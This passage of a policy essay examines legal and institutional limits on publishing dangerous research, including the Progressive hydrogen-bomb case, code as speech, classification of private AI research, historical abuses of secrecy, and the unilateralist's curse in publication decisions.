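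Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication on March 9 and granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. He conceded that nobody would build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He also thought people could debate disarmament without the technical details. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those papers were history and because the Atomic Energy Act authorised an injunction, which no statute had done in the earlier case. He likened the article to the troop movements in *Near*.

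Warren then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This is the formula p × H > B with an enormous H. If H is large enough, a judge can justify almost any restraint without looking hard at p. But the scientists supporting the magazine disputed p, because they thought that a country able to build such a bomb would also have physicists able to work out the idea.

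The government's case weakened over the next few months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found that a library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had a report on its open shelves that contained much of the same information. Officials had declassified the report by mistake. Charles Hansen, a California programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator. The *Madison Press Connection*, a small newspaper, printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

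The appeals court had heard arguments three days before Hansen's letter appeared, but it never ruled, so nobody knows whether the injunction would have survived or whether the Constitution lets Congress make a private person's own conclusions secret. Warren's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts. In 2002, Quist counted the case as the only lawsuit the government had brought over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply. The government prosecuted neither Morland nor Hansen, so no court decided whether it could punish them after publication.

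### Computer code and instructions for crime

Another question is whether computer programs count as speech. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules then treated encryption software as a munition, and State Department officials told him that he needed a licence to publish his code and, at first, his paper explaining it. He sued in 1995. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes his complaint that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm".

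Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. In December 1996 she held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A panel of the federal appeals court in California agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, that they faced no firm deadline and that their decisions were not subject to judicial review. The panel expressed no opinion on whether object code, the version that machines run, is speech, although Mark and Scher write that it denied this.

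The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules so that people could post encryption source code online after notifying officials. In 2003 a judge dismissed what was left of the lawsuit. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide how much regulation that protection allows. Judges have since given weight to what code does as well as what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

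Written instructions for committing a crime are speech, and how the law treats them depends largely on intent. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. That test suits a speech to an angry crowd much better than a technical manual, which may contain no advocacy and may not be used in a crime until years later.

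In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three people murdered by a contract killer sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer had followed. The publisher conceded, for the sake of argument, that it had intended to help criminals, and an appeals court let the suit proceed. A 1999 federal law takes a similar approach to teaching people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction. It punishes those who intend the instruction to be used for a violent federal crime, or who know that the learner plans to commit one.

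Neither rule would cover the microbiologist, who wants to help vaccine makers and has no particular criminal in mind. Congress could also try to punish reckless publication, but it's unclear whether the courts would allow it.

### Classifying private AI research

The government can already classify AI work that it does itself or pays for. For example, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Ordinary classification rules can cover those measurements because the government produces them, but not what a university or company discovers on its own.

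A law that let officials classify private AI research would forbid publication until officials approved it, which Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint. Courts would presume such a law unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment protects academic research and probably, though less strongly, commercial research. They nevertheless consider a classification scheme sound policy. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights (the numbers set in training), which is partly why they expect courts to be more lenient towards licensing the release of models.

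Supporters of classification might reply that Congress could restrict a few named kinds of dangerous result rather than a whole field, set short deadlines and make the government persuade a judge each time. That would answer White's complaint about missing authority and much of the objection in *Bernstein*. Warren also granted an injunction against an article whose effect would have been slow and uncertain. The argument is fairly persuasive for a paper that gives a working method for getting a widely used model to help design a pathogen. It is much less persuasive for a cheaper way to train models, since the harm would depend on what other people later built, and "immediate" would have to cover that long chain of events.

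Mark and Scher see a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, which already restricts private research. They suggest that it may have helped to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the Act's existence doesn't prove that it is constitutional, and the one court case that might have settled the question ended before it could. The nuclear rule was also unusually easy to apply because there were few outsiders to silence. Quist notes that for many years most American atomic information originated in government facilities. By contrast, private companies do most of the leading AI research, and many of the people who could repeat it live abroad.

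Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. If the comparison holds, it may support controlling chips more than controlling papers, since the Nth Country physicists' bomb design was useless without fissile material.

The nuclear law may already apply to AI companies. Zhang and Henderson argue that if a model explained how to build a nuclear weapon, its answer could well be Restricted Data, even if the model pieced it together from public sources. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Filtering is extremely difficult once anyone can download the weights, so the weights might also be "born secret". Zhang and Henderson add that a developer who has publicly warned about nuclear risks would find it hard to deny having had reason to believe the information could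 injure the country.

A developer would have good answers to this. Information that the government has declassified isn't Restricted Data, and under the 1998 regulations a privately generated answer wouldn't become Restricted Data unless the energy secretary or the deputy personally decided that it should. A company that warns of a risk and then tests for it looks careful. Zhang and Henderson's broad reading of "reason to believe" also rests on Warren's ruling, which no other court has to follow.

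The argument about weights should also distinguish a model that can reason its way to a weapon design from one that has memorised a secret document. A model that can only reason its way there resembles a physicist who may be able to work out a design herself. The Act restricts what she tells other people, but has never made her general ability a secret. If users can extract a memorised secret document from the weights, publishing them is much more like publishing the document. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and help developers test for them before release, but they also question whether restricting information is the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on the later steps towards a weapon.

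## How classifying agencies misuse secrecy

Overclassification, or keeping harmless documents secret, can happen for four reasons. An official may honestly misjudge the danger. He may classify by habit, because secrecy is the safe choice for him. He may want an advantage for himself or his agency, such as avoiding bad publicity. Or he may be hiding wrongdoing. Only the last two are abuses of classification, because they serve a purpose other than security.

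Outsiders often can't tell an honest classification error from deliberate concealment, since both documents carry the same stamp. The difference matters because clearer instructions can reduce honest errors but won't stop someone who is concealing a crime. Officials can also abuse a genuine secret. An official may classify a document that contains real weapon data only to hide an embarrassing paragraph on the next page.

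### Honest errors and habitual overclassification

An official who classifies something has to predict what an adversary could do with it, and even careful people get such predictions wrong. Vague instructions cause more mistakes. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told its staff to keep papers on human experiments secret. According to the *ACHRE Report* of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994, some staff thought this included routine checks on workers and accidental exposures. A Colonel Cooney explained that only experiments in which somebody deliberately put material into a person's body had to be kept secret.

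The confusion continued in February 1948, when Harold Hodge, chief pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, went through one chapter section by section. He protested that it described no experiments on people, unless measuring someone's height and weight counted as one. The commission's instruction had a bad motive, but the staff who applied it too broadly seem to have simply misunderstood it.

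Some official classification guides are still incomplete or vague. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine in fiscal 2024. Two didn't give a classification level for every item, and three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the user.

Honest mistakes in classification should sometimes release too much and sometimes withhold too much. Some do release too much, as when officials declassified the Los Alamos report that undermined the case against *The Progressive*. But insiders who criticise the system often complain of too much secrecy, which General John Hyten, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, in 2017 called "an impediment to our ability to conduct our operations". Incentives explain much of this imbalance towards secrecy.

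Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an official loses 100 points if he releases a document and it does harm, because there will be an inquiry and he may lose his job. Keeping the document secret costs him 0.1 points in paperwork, whether or not it is dangerous. If q is the chance that release would do harm, he expects to lose 100 × q by releasing the document and 0.1 by classifying it. He therefore classifies it whenever

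100 × q > 0.1

which means whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1%.

Suppose the public also loses 100 if a release does harm, but loses 5 whenever a document stays secret, because scientists repeat work and voters can't check what the government is doing. The right threshold for the public is then 5 ÷ 100, or 5%, so the official will wrongly classify every document whose chance of doing harm is between 0.1% and 5%.

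Suppose an official has 1,000 documents, each with a 1% chance of doing harm if released. If he released them all, about ten would do harm, and the public would lose 1,000 units. If he classified them all, the public would lose 5,000. But he himself would lose only 100 by classifying them, compared with 1,000 on average by releasing them, so he classifies them even if he is neither dishonest nor lazy.

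His threshold depends on the ratio of what he loses from secrecy to what he loses from a harmful release. It would rise to 5% if he lost 5 from secrecy, or if the penalty for a harmful release fell from 100 to 2. Cutting the penalty that far might make him careless with real secrets, so it is probably safer to make him lose more from secrecy. The executive order advises leaving information unclassified in cases of significant doubt, but this does little to change either loss. Complaints like Hyten's don't change them much either, because the people harmed by secrecy are seldom the ones who imposed it.

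In March 2017 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told American intelligence agencies that trying to eliminate risk "encourages over-classification" and that they should manage risk instead. The Federation of American Scientists objected that people who give this advice typically offer no examples of information that a risk avoider would classify and a risk manager would release. Without examples, an official can say he is managing risk and keep classifying as before.

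Nobody knows how much overclassification there is. In August 2025 the oversight office called it a longstanding systemic problem, but its annual report gives no number for classification decisions, let alone needless ones. The last government-wide figures, from 2017, count classification decisions, whether or not they were right. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, gave a House subcommittee a guess that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified.

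### Secrecy for an agency's advantage

An agency that runs a programme and also decides which papers about it are secret can use classification to avoid complaints and claims for damages. The early Atomic Energy Commission did this routinely. Until at least April 1949, its insurance and public relations staff reviewed medical research papers before declassification.

In September 1947 Albert Holland, the commission's acting medical adviser, proposed that a medical paper count as unclassified only if, among other conditions, it would not cause "mass hysteria" or encourage claims against the commission. In February 1948 the insurance branch worried that a report on the biochemical effects of radiation and metals "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of ...", though it couldn't predict that publication would unfairly damage the commission's interests.

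These officials weren't necessarily breaking the rules of the time. The advisory committee found that classification guidelines called for protecting the government's "prestige" as well as national security. It also acknowledged that some officials may have believed that bad publicity itself threatened security. That belief may have been sincere, since public anger could have disrupted the weapons programme. But the same reasoning would justify hiding almost any scandal at an agency that makes weapons.

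The commission's leaders said publicly that secrecy in science should be limited to matters of national security, and in 1951 a presidential order applied that rule to classification. Officials could still discourage publicity for information they hadn't classified. That same year, the Air Force's surgeon general sent out conclusions about the effects of radiation on the whole body, with a note that they were not classified but "should not be given general publicity".

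### The plutonium injections

In the best-documented case of classification used to hide wrongdoing, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then for the Atomic Energy Commission injected hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947. They wanted to know how much plutonium the body retains so they could protect workers who handled it. They didn't expect the injections to help the patients.

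*The AEC's Reaction*, part of the advisory committee's report, begins in December 1946, when Hymer Friedell, former deputy medical director of the wartime project, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients, both in Chicago. He argued that it would reveal nothing beyond what the existing declassification guide allowed.

The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Manhattan Project on January 1, 1947, and its officials learned of the injections. On February 28 a declassification officer concluded that the report on them could not be released. The officer complained that its "coldly scientific manner" would have "a very poor effect on the public". The report also did not say that the patients had consented. The officer warned that, unless other documents covered the legal side, the experimenters and the government "have been laid open to a devastating lawsuit", and that the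 publicity would have far-reaching results.

The officer thought it unlikely that the doctors had acted without consent. The committee couldn't tell what this opinion was based on and suggested that the officer might have included it to leave a suitable paper trail in case anybody sued. One of the Chicago doctors said in 1974 that the patients had given some form of oral consent, but the commission had no documents to prove it.

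On March 19 Major Brundage, the chief of the commission's Medical Division, agreed with its public relations staff that releasing the paper would be unwise, "primarily because of medical legal aspects". He added that scientists outside the commission couldn't get plutonium for experiments, so they didn't need the results. Neither reason concerned a foreign enemy. The commission reclassified the paper on March 31.

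In April Colonel O. G. Haywood applied the same reasoning to all such papers. In a memo that the Deseret News quoted in *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994), he ordered staff to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to classify it as secret.

Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, tried again in July. Hoylande Young, the laboratory's declassification officer, reported that the directors of its biology and health divisions saw no harm to the national interest in releasing the Chicago report and another on a patient in California. One of the directors had helped write the Chicago report. The commission refused, on the grounds that the doctors had experimented on people without any therapeutic purpose.

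By then the commission was setting rules for experiments on patients. In April its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that such experiments must offer some hope of treating the patient, and that at least two doctors must certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In November he asked for the patient's own "informed consent in writing". The seventeen injections that doctors had given before these letters met neither requirement.

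The commission would declassify earlier experiments only if they satisfied the new rules, so rules meant to protect future patients became a reason to hide how doctors had treated past ones. The commission also circulated the rules very little, so few outsiders could have used them to judge its conduct.

In 1950 Wright Langham of Los Alamos and doctors at Rochester prepared a full report on the plutonium injections. Shields Warren, the head of the commission's Division of Biology and Medicine, approved it for limited circulation as a Confidential document. Its data became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures, but the public couldn't see it until 1971, when the government downgraded it to "Official Use Only" after the scientist Patricia Durbin pressed for its release. It was then available on request. Bad public relations was reportedly still cited in the early 1970s as a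 reason for keeping other details secret.

Officials rarely write down their motives this plainly, so the case is unusually strong evidence of abuse, but it can't show how common the practice was. The advisory committee reported that the Department of Energy, which inherited the commission's files, could find only fragments of the records of the branches that reviewed human research for declassification. The committee also found that after about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of a human radiation experiment.

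Secrecy also made it harder to tell liars from people who didn't know the truth. The Harvard Crimson's *Official Denied Existence of Gov't Radiation* describes a 1950 letter in which a commission official named Thompson denied that the radiation experiments took place. Jonathan Moreno, who worked for the advisory committee, said that Thompson was either misinformed or covering up, and that "we don't know who knew what."

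The damage continued long after anyone could have sued over the original injections. Witnesses told the committee that the government had kept secrets from the American public rather than from the enemy. The committee concluded that too much secrecy in the short term eventually makes it harder for a government to keep the secrets it needs, because people stop trusting it. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* argues that needless secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests was probably a major reason the commission lost its credibility.

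### The accident report in *Reynolds*

On October 6, 1948, an engine of an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire during a flight to test secret electronic equipment, and the plane crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The government first refused to release the documents, citing its own regulations. Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter later claimed that the plane had carried confidential equipment and that disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. Judge William Kirkpatrick ordered the government to let him read the documents privately so he could decide whether they contained secrets. When it refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000.

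An appeals court agreed with him, but the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Under the ruling, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge must then decide from the circumstances whether there is "a reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. If there is, the judge should not insist on seeing it, even alone in chambers. The more a party needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but no amount of need can override the claim if military secrets are at stake.

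None of the justices had read the report, but the Court reasoned that a report on a plane testing secret equipment might well mention the equipment. It also thought the widows could have made their case by questioning the surviving crew, whom the government had offered to make available. The widows settled for $170,000.

The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, according to the ABA Journal's *A State Secrets Doctrine Is Born on March 9, 1953*. Judith Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, found it in February 2000 through the website of a man who collected accident reports as a hobby. She expected to read military secrets, but Fisher (2007) says in *The State Secrets Privilege* that she found only a few references to "secret equipment", which newspapers had mentioned the day after the crash.

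The report did contain evidence that the Air Force had been negligent. The Air Force had not installed heat shields on the engines, and nobody had briefed the engineers on how to use parachutes or get out of the plane. During the lawsuit, the widows' lawyers asked whether anyone had prescribed changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating and fires. The government answered no, which Fisher says was false.

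The families went back to court, accused the government of fraud and lost. The Third Circuit held in *Herring v. United States* (2005) that Finletter's words could be read as a truthful claim about the workings of the B-29 itself. The judges pointed out that the report named the electronics squadron and said the project needed a plane able to drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. They added that after fifty years it was nearly impossible to know which small details would have interested a Soviet spy. The Justice Department argued in its *Herring* brief that the government had no need to lie to win a new privilege, because its original Supreme Court brief in *Reynolds* had spent only a few pages on military secrets and had mainly claimed a much broader right to withhold documents.

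These arguments make deliberate fraud hard to prove, but they are not good reasons to withhold the whole report from a judge. Kirkpatrick could have removed the squadron's name and the altitude and given the widows the pages about heat shields. Fisher argues that the Court "took the risk of being fooled" by not looking at the report. Even if nobody fooled the Court, a judge who follows its test can hardly tell honest claims from dishonest ones. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the government had used the privilege in at least 900 cases by the time the families lost their appeal.

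### China's restrictions in January 2020

A genuine safety rule can also cover more information than safety requires. The Chinese magazine Caixin reported in February 2020 that a provincial health official had telephoned a genomics company on January 1, early in the Wuhan coronavirus outbreak, and told it to stop testing samples and destroy those it had. On January 3 the National Health Commission, China's top health authority, ordered laboratories to hand their samples to designated institutions or destroy them. It also forbade the laboratories to publish information about the disease without permission.

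That May, commission official Liu Dengfeng confirmed the order about samples and said its purpose was biosafety. The authorities had provisionally classed the unknown virus as highly dangerous, and some laboratories holding samples were not qualified to handle such a virus. That is a good reason to move or destroy samples, which can infect people if they escape, but it doesn't explain the restriction on publishing, because a genetic sequence can't infect anyone.

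Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had sequenced the COVID-19 virus by January 5, 2020, and told the authorities. On January 11, his Australian collaborator Edward Holmes posted the genome on a public website with Zhang's agreement. Government laboratories then released their own sequences. Zhang's laboratory closed for "rectification" the day after the posting, though he later denied that it had been shut for long. An Associated Press investigation found that June that three government laboratories had decoded the virus more than a week before China released the genome.

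Officials might have had other reasons for reviewing results before publication. An early mistake could have caused panic or sent doctors looking for the wrong virus, and a sequence can in principle help a skilled laboratory recreate a virus. But this virus was already spreading, and doctors and vaccine developers elsewhere needed the sequence to make tests and vaccines. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the sequence for their vaccine two days after Holmes posted the genome. Judged by the four conditions for withholding information, keeping the sequence back hurt defenders far more than attackers.

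The motive is less certain than in the plutonium case, because no Chinese memo plainly admitting a fear of embarrassment has come out. The Associated Press blamed tight control of information and competition within the public health system. If that is right, the delay was partly secrecy for advantage, because agencies were protecting their own control and perhaps their credit for the discovery. Caution and habit may also have contributed. An official who expects to be punished for an unauthorised release, but not for a week's delay, has much the same incentives as the official with the 0.1% threshold.

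### Whether secrecy weakens institutions

Kantrowitz (1989) argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that secrecy damages the institutions that use it and that the damage grows with time. His title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called secrecy the best weapon of a dictatorship and openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz thought that a democracy gains more from openness than its adversaries do.

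He limited his argument to the development of military technology during a long peacetime rivalry. He accepted that submarine positions should be secret, and that secrecy and surprise are essential in war. He also admitted that researchers like him are biased towards openness because they build their careers on publication.

The argument starts from the premise that technology improves as people try new ideas and discard the ones that fail. An inventor with an unwelcome idea usually has to win support outside the organisation first, which is much harder if the project is secret. Secrecy also makes errors harder to remove. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Critics can attack a cherished error in journals and meetings when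 the science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight, which the stronger side wins whether or not it is right.

Secrecy corrupts the people who use it. President Reagan's 1982 order on classification, like the current one, barred officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Kantrowitz read this list as a summary of what officials were tempted to do. When officials see a colleague gain from an abuse and go unpunished, they copy it, and the rule becomes harder to enforce as more of them do so.

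This takes time, and he thought that was why secret projects succeeded in the Second World War. Their staff came from open institutions and had not yet changed their habits. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

Kantrowitz's remedy was to run cheap, unclassified research alongside secret programmes and keep the two separate. The Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, would fail if an enemy could launch decoys that the defence couldn't tell from warheads. Kantrowitz would have kept decoy designs secret but made public the basic science of telling decoys from warheads, so that the public could judge whether the shield was likely to work.

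Kantrowitz found unlikely support in an objection from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. The NSA had opposed open research on cryptography by a handful of mathematicians because it feared the work would show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz inferred that the NSA expected a small open group to find things that those countries' best secret efforts would miss, and he asked whether the same might be true of America's secret efforts. The inference is clever but not conclusive, because the NSA may have been worried about countries with few good cryptographers.

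There is better evidence that secrecy can preserve errors. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* says that secrecy causes scientists to duplicate one another's work. It also says that a 1946 decision to release wartime research reportedly increased America's lead in microwave electronics and computing. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, summarises Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's argument that secrecy stopped the American government from assessing the Soviet Union accurately.

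Secrecy can mislead the public even when it is justified. In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy said that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Intelligence from secret flights over Soviet territory suggested otherwise, but his opponent couldn't reveal it without exposing a source the government had good reason to protect. Voters were therefore misinformed about the military balance when they elected Kennedy by a narrow margin.

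The most obvious objection to Kantrowitz is that secrecy has sometimes worked very well, including in peacetime. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking codes. The NSA already knew about it and asked them to keep it quiet. Academics didn't publish the method until around 1990. The NSA was founded in 1952, so after more than twenty years of secrecy it was still at least fifteen years ahead of open research in this area. That is hard to reconcile with steady decay, though one success doesn't show that the agency was efficient overall.

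Failures of secrecy, like failed attempts to suppress a publication, are easier to see than successes. The public learned of the NSA's lead only because one of the IBM researchers described it in 1994. But secret organisations also have good reason to hide their failures, and the plutonium papers came out only because a later government went looking for them. The known cases are therefore a poor sample for estimating how often secrecy succeeds.

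Many private companies develop products in secret and still function, which is another difficulty for Kantrowitz. He had part of an answer, because he was concerned with operations that face neither public scrutiny nor a free market. A company that refuses to give up a mistaken idea may lose customers when its product comes out, but a weapons programme may not face a comparable test unless there is a war.

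Openness between rival states can be dangerous. *The Limits of Transparency* (Aftergood, 2006) describes Kristin Lord's argument that greater transparency "is not an unmitigated good". Some disputes come from real conflicts of interest, and information about a weak country's forces may encourage a stronger one to attack. This is a good reason to conceal a current military weakness, but not to conceal what a government has done to its own citizens.

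Kantrowitz offered few examples and no measurements, so his claim that secrecy weakens institutions more and more over time remains unproven. If he is right, even a secret that stays useful eventually does more harm than good. If the harm instead stays roughly constant, an agency can reasonably keep a secret for as long as the benefit is larger. Even then, the benefit can fall below the harm, because it usually shrinks as adversaries make the same discoveries and the technology becomes obsolete.

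In November 1945 a committee under Richard Tolman, which advised on declassifying the Manhattan Project's research, accepted that some information needed protection for a time. But it thought disclosure served the nation's long-run interest, and by the long run it meant years rather than decades. Thirteen months later Friedell recommended releasing the Chicago plutonium report, but the public did not get the full account of the injections until 1971.

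## Who should decide: the author, the profession or an agency

Two people can agree that the microbiologist's vaccine paper should stay unpublished and still disagree about who should have the power to decide. One may trust her to withhold it, while the other wants an official who can stop her. Comparing p × H with B shows what an honest and perfectly informed person would do. Real people make mistakes, and whoever gets power over this paper will probably have it over many others, so the choice of who decides should depend on the mistakes each candidate tends to make.

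Unlike a wrong decision to publish, a wrong refusal can be corrected later, but how easily depends greatly on who made it.

| Decider | Knowledge | Likely bias | Who can correct a mistake | How a wrong refusal ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Knows the science, but little about attackers | Usually towards publishing | Nobody, unless she asks for advice | She changes her mind, or someone else finds the result |
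| Journal or professional panel | Knows the field, but little about attackers | Usually towards publishing | A second panel or a rival journal | The author publishes elsewhere |
| Court | Knows what the two sides present | No stake in publishing, but may defer to official warnings | Higher courts and public critics | A judge lifts the order, often after months |
| Agency | Has secret intelligence, but may misjudge the science | Towards secrecy | Mostly other insiders | Officials declassify, sometimes after decades |

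### What the deciders know and want

The Australian mousepox paper shows why scientists may be poor judges of danger. To use the result against people, terrorists would also have needed smallpox. Selgelid (2009), in *Governance of dual-use research*, points out that only intelligence and security experts, if anyone, knew how likely terrorists were to get it, and they kept the details classified. Scientists without clearance therefore couldn't estimate the probability properly. They also need publications to advance their careers, and probably care more about science than security. Selgelid thinks officials, by contrast, tend to favour security and may not understand why a finding matters to science.

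Authors sometimes have selfish reasons to keep quiet, too. After researchers withheld the genetic sequence of a supposedly new botulinum toxin, a commentary quoted by Lewis and colleagues called it unethical to impede competitors "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that organisations without legal protection may suppress risk information that others need.

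Journals see more papers than any one author, but many editors have had little preparation for making this decision. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey from around 2011 in which David Resnik and colleagues contacted 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had reviewed such papers without ever having heard the term "dual use".

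Editors who receive papers on making viruses more dangerous have "almost always opted for full publication", according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018). This is weaker evidence of bias towards publication than it looks, because American policy offered only open publication or classification, and classification was impractical for work that laboratories had done in the open.

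In 2005 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an American government advisory board, voted unanimously in favour of publishing a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Selgelid reports that the journal's editor-in-chief then wrote that he would have published it even if the board had voted against it. An expert panel doesn't always favour publication, and the board later recommended against publishing the H5N1 papers, but editors were free to ignore its advice.

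German institutions have disagreed about whether such panels are enough. In 2014 the national academy of sciences and the country's main research funder proposed that research institutions review security risks themselves, and later suggested using existing ethics committees. The German Ethics Council wanted a legal duty to consult a national commission. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, favours combining self-control with legal oversight. Ethics committees typically include doctors, a judge and an ethicist, but have no established links to security agencies. Their rules also mainly govern colleagues, but most people likely to misuse the research are outsiders.

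Courts have no career interest in publishing and no agency to protect. But the judge in the hydrogen bomb case had to rely on rival experts, and his order kept the magazine from publishing its article for about six months without any higher court ruling on it.

An agency's mistakes can last much longer. The Atomic Energy Act was the first American law to restrict scientific information with no real end date, according to *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World* in Issues in Science and Technology. Even a refusal that officials later reverse can do permanent harm, such as deaths that a better vaccine would have prevented.

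A mixed panel could cover some of these gaps. The workshop participants suggested giving people different levels of detail about AI risks according to their security clearance and legal mandate. A biology panel could likewise include scientists with clearance, but they might be unable to explain their decisions to colleagues, which would make the panel's mistakes harder to correct. Navaie proposes that named committee members sign their reasons for each restriction and publish the basic rationale without the dangerous content. If someone contests the decision, a second committee with at least half new members would review it.

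### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 laboratories have independently found the vaccine result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. The 20 scientists in charge all mean well, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%.

This is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, express as

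P = 1 − (1 − e)^N

where e is each person's chance of wrongly judging release safe, N is the number of people who can release the information, and P is the chance that at least one does. Nobody has to be selfish or reckless. The average scientist in the example isn't too optimistic either, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Auctions have the same problem, since the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

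A norm that only some people follow gives limited protection. If ten of the 20 agree to stay silent regardless of their own judgment, the chance of release falls only to 40%. If 19 agree, it falls to 5%.

These figures apply when people make their mistakes independently. If all 20 scientists rely on the same flawed risk assessment, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of release is only 5%. Most real groups are between these two extremes.

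The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something. If a harmless paper needs approval from 20 reviewers, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will stop it. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A classification system that lets many offices object will suppress too much even if every official is honest.

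They suggest three kinds of remedy. The scientists can share their evidence and reasoning, although they may not know who the others are, and the discussion may itself spread the hazard. Each scientist can become more cautious by asking what it would mean if all the others had decided against publishing. Or the scientists can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

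A group decision needn't be complicated. In principle, the scientists could let one of them decide, chosen by an arbitrary rule such as height, which would bring the chance of a wrong release back to 5%. More sensibly, they could follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority of the 20 would wrongly vote to publish is less than one in a billion. In practice the risk would be much higher, because a vote does not correct an error that everyone shares.

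Private caution works less well than a vote. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers people who each form an impression of whether a paper would do good and are right 75% of the time. If 15 of them simply act on their impressions, at least one will publish a harmful paper about 99% of the time.

A more careful scientist notices that her choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent. Their silence suggests that they think the paper is harmful, so she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, their silence is no evidence of what they think, and she might as well trust her own impression. In the model's solution, each person with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then still comes out about 43% of the time, and a beneficial one stays unpublished about 18% of the time. With a majority vote, either mistake happens less than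 2% of the time.

Society already has ways to deal with many over-optimistic decisions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, imagines a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The chemist should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where nobody may catch the mistake in time. Publishing a weapon design is similar, because no later testing stage follows it.

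### When the lone dissenter is right

The obvious objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice, since many advances came from people whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), called it "embarrassing" that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The published version leaves out Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers.

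One reply is that people remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget those who did damage. Another is that people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If people are still too deferential, removing the curse could make things worse.

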